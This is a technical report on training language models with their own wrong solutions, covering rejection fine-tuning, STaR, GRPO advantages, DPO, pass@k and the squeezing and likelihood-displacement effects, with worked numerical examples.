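# Training language models on their own wrong answers to improve reasoning

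## What it means to train on a model's wrong answers

Language models can learn to reason from model-written solutions. A model attempts the same mathematics or programming problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the marked attempts become training data. The common method trains the model on the right attempts and discards the wrong ones. Other methods train on the wrong attempts too. Most of these methods make a wrong attempt less probable, some look for the step where it failed, and a few teach the model to copy it.

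Training only on a model's correct solutions can mean discarding a large share of what it generates. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On average, 53 were correct, on grade-school word problems from the model's own training set, GSM8K. Harder problems leave more wrong solutions to discard, and *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the common practice of discarding them as wasteful.

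### One problem, eight attempts

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use a very easy problem as their illustration. Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 away; how many are left? Suppose a model samples these eight solutions:

| Sample | Steps | Answer | Checker's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 2 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 | correct |
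| 2 | 2 − 1 = 1, 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | correct |
| 3 | 3 − 1 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 | correct |
| 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 | wrong |
| 5 | 3 + 2 = 5, 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 | wrong |
| 6 | 3 − 2 = 1, 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | wrong |
| 7 | 3 + 2 = 6, 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 | wrong |
| 8 | 3 × 2 = 6, 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 | wrong |

All eight are synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. The checker is the program, sometimes another model, that marks them. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs tests. In this report, a sample is correct if the checker accepts it and wrong otherwise. Many papers use "positive" and "negative" instead.

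The mark describes the answer, not the reasoning. Sample 3 contains a spurious step, since it multiplies where it should add and gets 4 only because 2 × 2 happens to equal 2 + 2. Sample 5 starts correctly but goes wrong at its second step. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) report that real data also has good steps in wrong samples and bad steps in correct ones. Any method that trains on whole solutions has this mismatch between the mark and the quality of the steps.

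The model in training is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over solutions y to a problem x. It produces a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything before it. A solution of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why log π appears in every formula below. The probabilities of all possible solutions to a problem add up to one, so training that raises some of them must lower others.

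### Raising the probability of correct samples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes given solutions and raises their probability token by token. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, where 𝔼 stands for an average over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which comes from Yuan and colleagues, uses the same loss on the model's own samples and multiplies each by the checker's mark v, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

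$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}} \big[\, v(x,y)\, \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The symbol π<sub>SFT</sub> is the fine-tuned model that produced the samples. Yuan and colleagues added two filters. They dropped any solution whose arithmetic failed when Python recomputed it, and they kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. For Alice's apples, samples 1, 2 and 3 would all pass both filters. Sample 3 would pass because its arithmetic is correct, even though it is the wrong calculation for the problem.

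### Rewards of plus one and minus one

Reinforcement learning describes the same situation in terms of reward. The policy gradient is the change to the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi} \big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big], \qquad r \in \{+1, -1\}$$

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes solution y more probable. A reward of +1 moves the model in that direction, and a reward of −1 moves it in the opposite direction. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that filtering for correct answers approximates this formula with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so wrong samples contribute nothing.

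With unlimited fresh samples, replacing 0 with −1 as the score for a wrong answer would double the size of the gradient but leave its direction unchanged. This is because the total probabilities of correct and wrong solutions add up to one, so raising the first lowers the second. But a training step has a limited number of samples, such as eight or sixty-four. If three of eight solutions to the problem about Alice's apples are correct, a step that scores failures as 0 raises the probability of those three texts. A step that scores failures as −1 also lowers the probability of the other five, and the probability they lose shifts to other texts.

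The formula assumes on-policy training, in which the samples come from the current model. Training on samples from an older or different model is off-policy. RFT becomes off-policy once its first update changes the model.

A raw reward ignores how hard the problem was. Most algorithms therefore replace it with an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a sample did than expected. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to supply the expectation. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, takes it from the group of samples for the same problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses the definition unchanged, with rewards of 1 and 0:

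$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

G is the size of the group. For Alice's apples, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct sample gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. Every token in a sample gets the same advantage, so the good first step of sample 5 gets −0.77, as does the bad second step.

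The sizes change with the problem's difficulty. If only one sample in eight were correct, it would get +2.65 and the seven wrong ones −0.38 each. If seven were correct, the one wrong sample would get −2.65. If all eight were wrong, every numerator would be zero and the problem would provide no training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation therefore favours problems on which nearly all the samples are correct or nearly all are wrong. One later variant drops the division, but according to the same book, this puts less weight on problems with only a few correct answers among many wrong ones, and those may be the informative ones. The full GRPO algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model.

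### Pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs of replies of which a person preferred one. In reasoning work the checker takes the person's place: y<sup>+</sup> is a correct sample, y<sup>−</sup> a wrong one. The table above yields 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

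The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the correct sample's probability then doubles and the wrong one's halves, the difference between the log-ratios, multiplied by a β of 0.1, is 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

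The loss depends only on that gap, so it falls to the same 0.63 if the correct sample's probability halves and the wrong one's drops to an eighth.

A weight in the gradient makes the update from a pair smaller the better the model already separates the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate, an early sign that lowering probabilities needs more care than raising them.

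### Counting successes: pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt is one way to judge the result. Another is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Drawing exactly k samples and looking gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

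$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}} \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n without replacement are all wrong. For Alice's apples n is 8 and c is 3. Pass@1 is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. For pass@2 there are 28 ways to pick two samples and 10 ways to pick two wrong ones, which gives 1 − 10/28, about 0.64. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.375)², gives 0.61, and it comes out too low on average as well as here. (Sample 3 counts as a success throughout, spurious step and all.)

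A model's pass@k score depends heavily on k, the number of samples it gets per problem. Codex, the OpenAI programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Zhu and colleagues treat pass@1 as a measure of how reliably a model produces a correct solution in one attempt, and pass@k at large k as a measure of how varied its correct solutions are. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k.

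### What to do with a wrong sample

The options come down to six:

- Discard it, as STaR and RFT do.
- Lower its probability, either on its own, as the policy gradient and GRPO do, or against a correct partner, as in DPO.
- Locate the faulty step and aim the penalty there. In sample 5 that would spare "3 + 2 = 5" and hit "5 + 1 = 6".
- Imitate it, by fine-tuning on it as if it were correct.
- Repair it, or train the model to notice a slip and put it right before going on.
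- Train a separate checker on it: V-STaR fits a second model to pairs of correct and wrong samples and uses that model to choose among many candidate solutions, while the solver itself still trains only on correct ones.

Imitation seems to differ from the other ways of training on wrong answers because the SFT loss falls whenever the model gives a training text more probability, whether that text should be copied or avoided. Fine-tuning on sample 6 should therefore make the model more likely to subtract when Alice buys apples. Setlur and colleagues use DPO instead of plain fine-tuning on wrong samples, which they say would encourage more errors. Zelikman and colleagues rely on a related idea, which they openly call an assumption, that solutions that reach the correct answer are of better quality than solutions that do not. This is hard to doubt on average, but it can fail for individual samples,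 since the one step in sample 4 is right and the second step in sample 3 is wrong.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two defects in simply flipping the sign of the SFT loss: the reversed loss has no lower bound, and it doesn't specify what the model should do instead. As a wrong sample's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, log π falls from −4.6 to −9.2, and it can keep falling indefinitely, so training keeps pushing the probability down. An older remedy replaces log p with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. That loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.01 at p = 0.01, and zero at p = 0, so the pressure fades once the token has become rare, but the loss still doesn't specify a replacement.

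### A short history

The remedy just described, unlikelihood training, comes from *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) and was first used to make generated text less dull, not to improve reasoning. When their standard model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human writing. Self-training for reasoning began with correct solutions. STaR (2022) had a model solve problems, fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the loop with the improved model. The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because failures gave no training signal. STaR therefore showed the model the right answer as a hint and had it write a new solution, but the failed attempt still went unused. In 2024 researchers began to use failed attempts.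 V-STaR used them to train a checker, and Setlur and colleagues reported that wrong samples, with credit assigned step by step, were worth as much as eight times more synthetic data. From 2025 reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards became central, and Zhu and colleagues single out DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 as models trained this way. Such algorithms routinely lower the probability of wrong samples, and Zhu and colleagues also tried training on wrong samples alone.

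## Training on correct answers only

Any method that trains on wrong answers has to beat the simpler method of fine-tuning on correct samples alone. The simpler method often works well at first, but the gains shrink as the model trains on more of its own solutions, and performance sometimes gets worse.

### The loop

Three methods set the pattern. STaR and RFT have already appeared above. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) added ReST-EM in *Beyond Human Data*, and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models. All three build on the same loop, although RFT goes through it only once:

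1. Sample solutions to each training problem from the current model.
2. Drop every solution whose final answer the checker rejects.
3. Fine-tune on the rest.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

| | STaR | RFT | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem | 1, always taking the likeliest token | up to 100 | 32 for mathematics, 64 for code |
| Correct samples kept | 1 | one per distinct list of equations | at most 10 |
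| Problems with no correct sample | another try, with the answer as a hint | human-written solution only | dropped |
| Rounds | until accuracy stops rising | 1 | several |

In each case, step 3 starts from the original model rather than the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues compared this with ReST, an older method that keeps training the same model in every round. The two did about equally well on the programming problems used for training, but restarting did much better on a different programming test.

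The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step builds a target distribution q by reweighting the current model's solutions with the reward r, which is 1 or 0:

$$q_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; r(x,y)\,\pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The second step fits the next model to that target, which amounts to fine-tuning on the correct samples. Suppose the model's probabilities match the eight samples for Alice's apples exactly, so samples 1, 2 and 3 each have a probability of one eighth. A perfect fit would raise each to one third. Sample 3, with its spurious step, gains as much as the two sound solutions. A second round on this problem would change nothing, because the checker would already accept everything the model writes. Further rounds help only if what the model learns on some problems improves its answers to others.

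Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the resulting model solved 10.7% of problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. On sums of two numbers with up to five digits, 16 rounds of STaR raised accuracy from near zero to 89.5%.

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, RFT helped smaller models more. One round raised GSM8K accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 43.0% to 49.1% for LLaMA-13B, but left LLaMA-33B at about 54.5%. With 100 samples per training problem, the 33B model produced 89 correct solutions with fewer than three distinct lists of equations among them, while the 7B model produced 53 with more than five. Keeping all the duplicates hardly changed accuracy, so the improvement seems to depend on the number of different solutions. That number grows slowly with more sampling.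 For the 7B model, it rose from 1.4 per problem with 3 samples to 5.3 with 100. Pooling solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy further, to 49.3%.

Removing duplicates can give flawed reasoning more weight. If fifty samples follow a sound method and one reaches the right answer by a fluke, RFT keeps one copy of each, so both get equal weight. Yuan and colleagues still got better results on three of four models when they removed duplicates, so the extra variety apparently outweighed this drawback on GSM8K.

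In ReST-EM, drawing new samples from the improved model after each round helped slightly more on MATH, a set of competition problems, than drawing them all in one round. The large PaLM 2 model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times the usual number of samples. On APPS, a set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round lowered the test score even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems for APPS, compared with 7,500 for MATH.

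### What a model's own solutions are worth

Setlur and colleagues measured the baseline more systematically before they turned to wrong samples. They had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems resembling those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions, which they assumed to be correct after light filtering. They then fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, on growing amounts of this data. With D synthetic problems, the test error fell roughly as

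$$\text{error} \propto D^{-0.15}\ \text{(GSM8K)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto D^{-0.05}\ \text{(MATH)}$$

Errors fall slowly as the training data grows. Doubling the data removes about 10% of the remaining errors on GSM8K and about 3% on MATH. If these trends continued, halving the error would take about 100 times as many problems on GSM8K and about a million times as many on MATH.

In the next step, RFT, Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned 7B model, kept up to four correct and varied ones, and trained the original DeepSeek model on them. This beat training on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini at every data size, even though those models are stronger. At best, it did as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems would have.

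Part of the advantage could come from having four solutions to each problem instead of one. To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained on one self-written solution per problem, using the same problems. This still beat training on the stronger models' solutions, by a little over one percentage point. They explain the gain by saying that a model's own solutions are easier to fit. Even before fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model assigns a higher probability to its own solutions than to GPT-4's, so it has less unfamiliar text to learn. Earlier research found that models tend to memorise unfamiliar training text instead of learning something general from it.

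Singh and colleagues ran a similar control on about 5,000 MATH problems, using either one human-written or one model-written solution for each. Training on the model-written solutions again worked better. In another of their experiments, however, the small PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the problems. Familiar text therefore helps when both sources cover the same problems, but a stronger model can still be the better source if it solves problems that the learner cannot.

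### Where more correct solutions stop helping

The twofold gain has a limit. Setlur and colleagues kept the set of problems fixed, at 8,000 or 16,000, and increased the number of self-written correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. Test error fell at first and then levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually rose.

They attribute this to spurious steps, which are wrong or unnecessary steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer. In one example, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that. The model correctly adds the gifts to get $45, then states that Betty needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total, a figure that plays no role in the solution. It then states that she needs 100 / 2 = $50 and subtracts 45 to get the right answer, $5. In another example, a recipe calls for half as many teaspoons of salt as cups of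 flour, and there are 16 cups of flour. The model unnecessarily converts teaspoons into cups, divides 128 by 16, and gets 8, which happens to be correct.

Both solutions pass a final-answer check, and fine-tuning on them trains the model to write the valid step after the bad one as if it followed from it. Imitation learning researchers call this causal confusion. The model recovers from the bad step on the training problem but may not on a new one.

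To test the explanation, Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps at random points in correct solutions. They chose steps after which their fine-tuned model usually went on to a wrong answer. The solutions still ended in the right answer, so the checker would have accepted them. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated the data, and often wrote more steps of the same kind.

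This shows that spurious steps can do harm. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original levelling off, because randomly inserted steps are cruder, and probably more frequent, than the ones a model writes itself. Repetition may also contribute. Yuan and colleagues found that taking more samples of the same problems brings fewer and fewer new solutions, and overfitting would produce a similar curve.

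However, other experiments also suggest that training on correct answers reached by bad reasoning can make a model worse. Zelikman and colleagues tried to solve more problems by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This produced more right answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. On the addition task, the written working eventually became meaningless. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that STaR's hints had a similar effect, since a model that knows the answer can reach it without valid reasoning.

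### Programs that are right for the wrong reasons

The clearest case of decline over repeated rounds comes from outside mathematics. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024) trained CodeLlama-7B to answer questions about pictures by writing short Python programs. The programs call other models, such as an object detector, and combine their results. The checker runs each program and compares its output with the known answer. The training set had about 10,000 questions of roughly 100 types.

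Accuracy rose at first, but further rounds made the programs worse. Khan and colleagues attribute this to flawed programs that reach the right answer. For example, a program for a question about an empty plastic basket may never check that the basket is plastic, yet still answer correctly for many pictures, so the next round trains on it. This happens often when questions have few possible answers. Zelikman and colleagues had already warned that many poor solutions to yes-or-no questions would be kept for training.

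Khan and colleagues fixed the problem with little human work. They looked for question types on which training accuracy fell over time, corrected one flawed program for each, and included the corrected version in the prompt when the model sampled programs for that type. Self-training then became stable and improved accuracy on all but a few types. The trained model scored 59.2% on held-out questions, up from 50.0%. These results support their explanation, though a good example in the prompt might also have helped for other reasons.

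The programs also became more alike, with the number of distinct program structures falling by almost half over the rounds. This leaves later rounds with less to choose from, though the loss isn't necessarily bad in itself if those structures were poor.

### Repeated rounds with newer models

These experiments used models that are now old. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, ran three rounds of STaR on six models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families. They compared it with a variant that also uses the wrong samples, though not as solutions to copy or penalise. The variant fine-tunes on correct solutions as usual, and also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given solution is correct. The figures are accuracy on MATH, in per cent:

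| Model | Before training | Correct solutions only | With yes/no judgements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.30 | 3.46 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.56 | 7.38 | 8.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.30 | 13.46 | 14.42 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.44 | 38.16 | 42.34 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.66 | 43.20 | 43.50 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.86 | 49.52 | 49.76 |

Correct-only training clearly helped two of the six models, clearly hurt one and barely changed the Llamas' scores. Adding the judgements gave five of the six models a higher score, but the difference for the two larger Qwen models is a few tenths of a point, which could easily be noise. Even the best correct-only result is modest compared with what prompting can achieve. The untrained Qwen-3-8B scored 55.16% when Yeom and colleagues prompted it to reason more slowly.

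They also argue that training only on correct answers makes models overconfident, because the training data has no examples of answers that deserve low confidence. Their evidence is mixed. Correct-only training widened the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.09 to 0.27 for Qwen-3-4B, but narrowed it slightly for Qwen-3-8B, from 0.20 to 0.18.

*EvoCoT* (2025) describes a related method in which a model generates its own reasoning for problems with known answers and is then trained on a curriculum built from that reasoning. The method uses reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure test of the baseline, but the gains stopped just as early. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 63.6 to 66.7 over two rounds and did not improve in the third. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9. Llama3.1-8B improved slightly in the first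 round and got worse in the next two.

Planning gives a more encouraging result. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning on valid plans alone improved models and enabled them to solve harder tasks. The difference may be partly due to how answers are checked. In classical planning, a plan is valid only if every action in it is possible when it comes up, so a plan with an impossible step fails the check, whereas a mathematics solution with a bad step can pass.

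The amount of data per round matters as well. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, studied loops that train on the same number n₀ of accepted samples in every round. They proved that, under mild assumptions, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the model stays short of the best possible reward by at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{n_0}}$$

where c is a positive constant, however many rounds it runs. The cause is random variation in each batch, which never averages out if the batches stay the same size. In a simple case that they solved exactly, the best plan multiplies the amount of data by a fixed factor each round. Growing batches also beat constant ones when they trained a language model on grade-school mathematics. Some of the plateaus above may therefore come from a fixed data budget and not from spurious steps. But the theory takes the reward as the measure of quality,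 so larger batches would not remove a bad step that the checker accepts.

### What a checker can and cannot prevent

Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Filtering the output can prevent this. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. The digits degraded badly without a filter, but with one they became sharper than at the start and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

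Their theory explains both the gain and its limit. It uses linear regression, where the "model" is a list of coefficients θ that predicts a number y from inputs x. The checker has its own imperfect estimate θ<sub>c</sub> and accepts a synthetic example when

$$|\,y - x^{\top}\theta_c\,| \;\le\; r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

Here r sets how strict the check is, and σ<sub>c</sub> allows for noise. In the short run, filtering removes random error and the estimate can improve. In the long run, the model converges to θ<sub>c</sub> from any starting point. A stricter check changes how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges to. Unless the checker is exactly right, the early gains level off and may reverse.

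This is only an analogy for reasoning, since regression has no intermediate steps, but it fits Setlur's and Khan's results, in which training moves the model towards whatever the checker accepts, including spurious steps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies when checked samples can improve a regression model without any new real answers, for varying levels of strictness in the check and noise in the samples.

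The checker also needs information that the model lacks. *SeRL* (2025) replaces the known answers with the model's majority vote, counting the most common answer among its samples as correct. Accuracy on a single attempt can then rise towards the accuracy of the vote, but cannot exceed it on the training problems. Continued progress would require the vote itself to improve from round to round, but for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the accuracy of a 16-sample vote on 500 MATH problems did not keep rising.

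## What penalising a wrong answer does to the model's other answers

Penalising a wrong solution lowers its probability without specifying which other solutions should become more likely. The probability sometimes goes to the right solution and sometimes to another wrong one, and in several experiments the right solution also became less likely.

### One update at one token

Before writing a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits and written z, become probabilities through the softmax function:

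$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Zhu and colleagues analysed a very simple loss for a wrong sample: the average probability of its tokens. Take one of those tokens, y, with probability p. Differentiating the softmax and taking a step of size η downhill changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,p(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,p\,\pi_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

Penalising a token lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Rewarding a correct sample does the reverse, raising the sampled token's logit and lowering all the others, including those of tokens that would have begun an equally good solution.

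Sample 5 for Alice's apples, "3 + 2 = 5, 5 + 1 = 6", goes wrong at the second plus sign. Suppose that at this point the model gives "+" a probability of 0.50, the correct "−" 0.30, "×" 0.15 and "÷" 0.05. One update with a step size of 2, large enough to make the effect visible, gives:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| + (penalised) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.324 |
| − (right) | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.433 |
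| × | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.186 |
| ÷ | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.056 |

The last column is each old probability multiplied by e raised to the change in its logit, then divided by the sum of these products, 0.935. The correct sign is now the most likely, although the update used no correct samples.

Now suppose the model hardly considers subtraction and is torn between two errors:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
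|---|---|---|---|
| + (penalised) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.272 |
| × (also wrong) | 0.49 | +0.49 | 0.719 |
| − (right) | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.0091 |

The penalty moves probability from one wrong token to another, "×". The right token's logit rises slightly, but the logit of "×" rises much more, so the right token's probability falls by about 9% and the chance of an error goes from 0.990 to 0.991.

The outcome in this second case depends on step size and sampling. With a step of 0.1, the right token's probability would rise slightly, from 0.01 to 0.010007, and would start to fall only after a few more penalties on "+" had made "×" the most likely token. If the model drew many samples and training penalised both errors as often as they appeared, the right token would gain on average, but its logit would rise by only about 0.01 per unit of step size. So penalties help quickly only when the right continuation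 is already fairly likely.

### Where the freed probability goes

This rule distributes the freed probability according to the probabilities the model already assigns, which is why Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as refining existing knowledge rather than teaching new behaviour. An entropy bonus, another common way to keep a model's output varied, instead rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly, so it raises implausible tokens as well as plausible ones. In the first example above, an entropy bonus with a step size of 1 would raise the logit of "−" by only 0.02, compared with 0.11 for "×" and 0.09 for "÷".

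The penalty barely changes the probability p of a token when p is close to 1, because the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. Much of a wrong solution is routine text to which the model correctly assigns a high probability, such as an equals sign after "3 + 2", so penalising the whole solution has little effect on most of that text.

Updates also stop once the model stops making the error, because there are no wrong samples left to penalise. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a built-in protection against overfitting, but they also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on wrong samples alone. Performance did not decline when they also rewarded correct samples at a tenth of the weight.

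In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues divide each token's probability by its value at the time of sampling, as PPO and GRPO do, which cancels one factor of p in the rule at the start of an update. The penalised token's logit then falls by η(1 − p) and each alternative's rises by ηπ<sub>v</sub>. A penalty still barely changes the logit of a near-certain token, but it now lowers a rare token's logit by almost the full η. Penalties in DPO have the same form because its loss uses log-probabilities.

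### The squeezing effect

Strongly penalising a wrong token that is already unlikely can also make the right token less likely. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.60, the right token 0.30, another 0.09 and a wrong one 0.01. Penalising the wrong token in this way with a step size of 1 lowers its probability from 0.010 to 0.002. The likeliest token rises from 0.60 to 0.68, and the right token falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The wrong token lost only 0.008, so nearly all of the likeliest token's gain came from the other two.

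Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, penalising a label always lowers its probability and always raises that of whichever other label was most likely beforehand. The remaining labels tend to gain probability if they were already likely and lose it if they were unlikely. The effect is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on few options, as trained language models usually do, and when the penalised label was already unlikely. It helps when the most likely other label is the correct answer.

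To follow the effect from one text to another, they split the result of a small update into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

Here x<sub>u</sub> is the input used in the update, and x<sub>o</sub> is the input on which we observe the change. G is the push on the logits, as derived above. K measures how strongly the model's parameters link the two inputs, so a push on one text also moves texts that the model treats as similar. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and the squeezing arises in this conversion.

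They tested this with DPO on 5,000 pairs of chat replies, using Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. As training went on, the preferred replies, the rejected replies and every rephrasing of either became less likely. The likelihood of the rephrasings fell faster for rejected replies than for preferred ones, which fits the role of K.

To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred reply. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred replies from −130 to −90. The model now gave much more probability to its top choices, whether or not they made a good reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models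 sometimes repeat phrases after such training.

Their remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones before running DPO. The rejected replies are then no longer improbable when the penalties begin, so the squeezing is weaker. Before DPO, the model trained this way was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Training on rejected chat replies first does little harm because they are often reasonable, but it is less clear that this holds for wrong answers in mathematics.

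A later paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, traces squeezing to the curvature of the loss. Penalising an answer makes the gap between the model's prediction and its target grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. As a remedy, the paper proposes an optimiser that accounts for this curvature.

### When the right answer resembles the wrong one

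Squeezing depends on how likely the penalised answer is. A second cause of harm is similarity between the two answers in a pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement, and they produced it in about the simplest setting possible. The model reads a statement and answers with a single token whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and averaged the results over ten prompts:

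| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token, before → lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
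| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. But training OLMo and Gemma to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely, the opposite of the intended effect.

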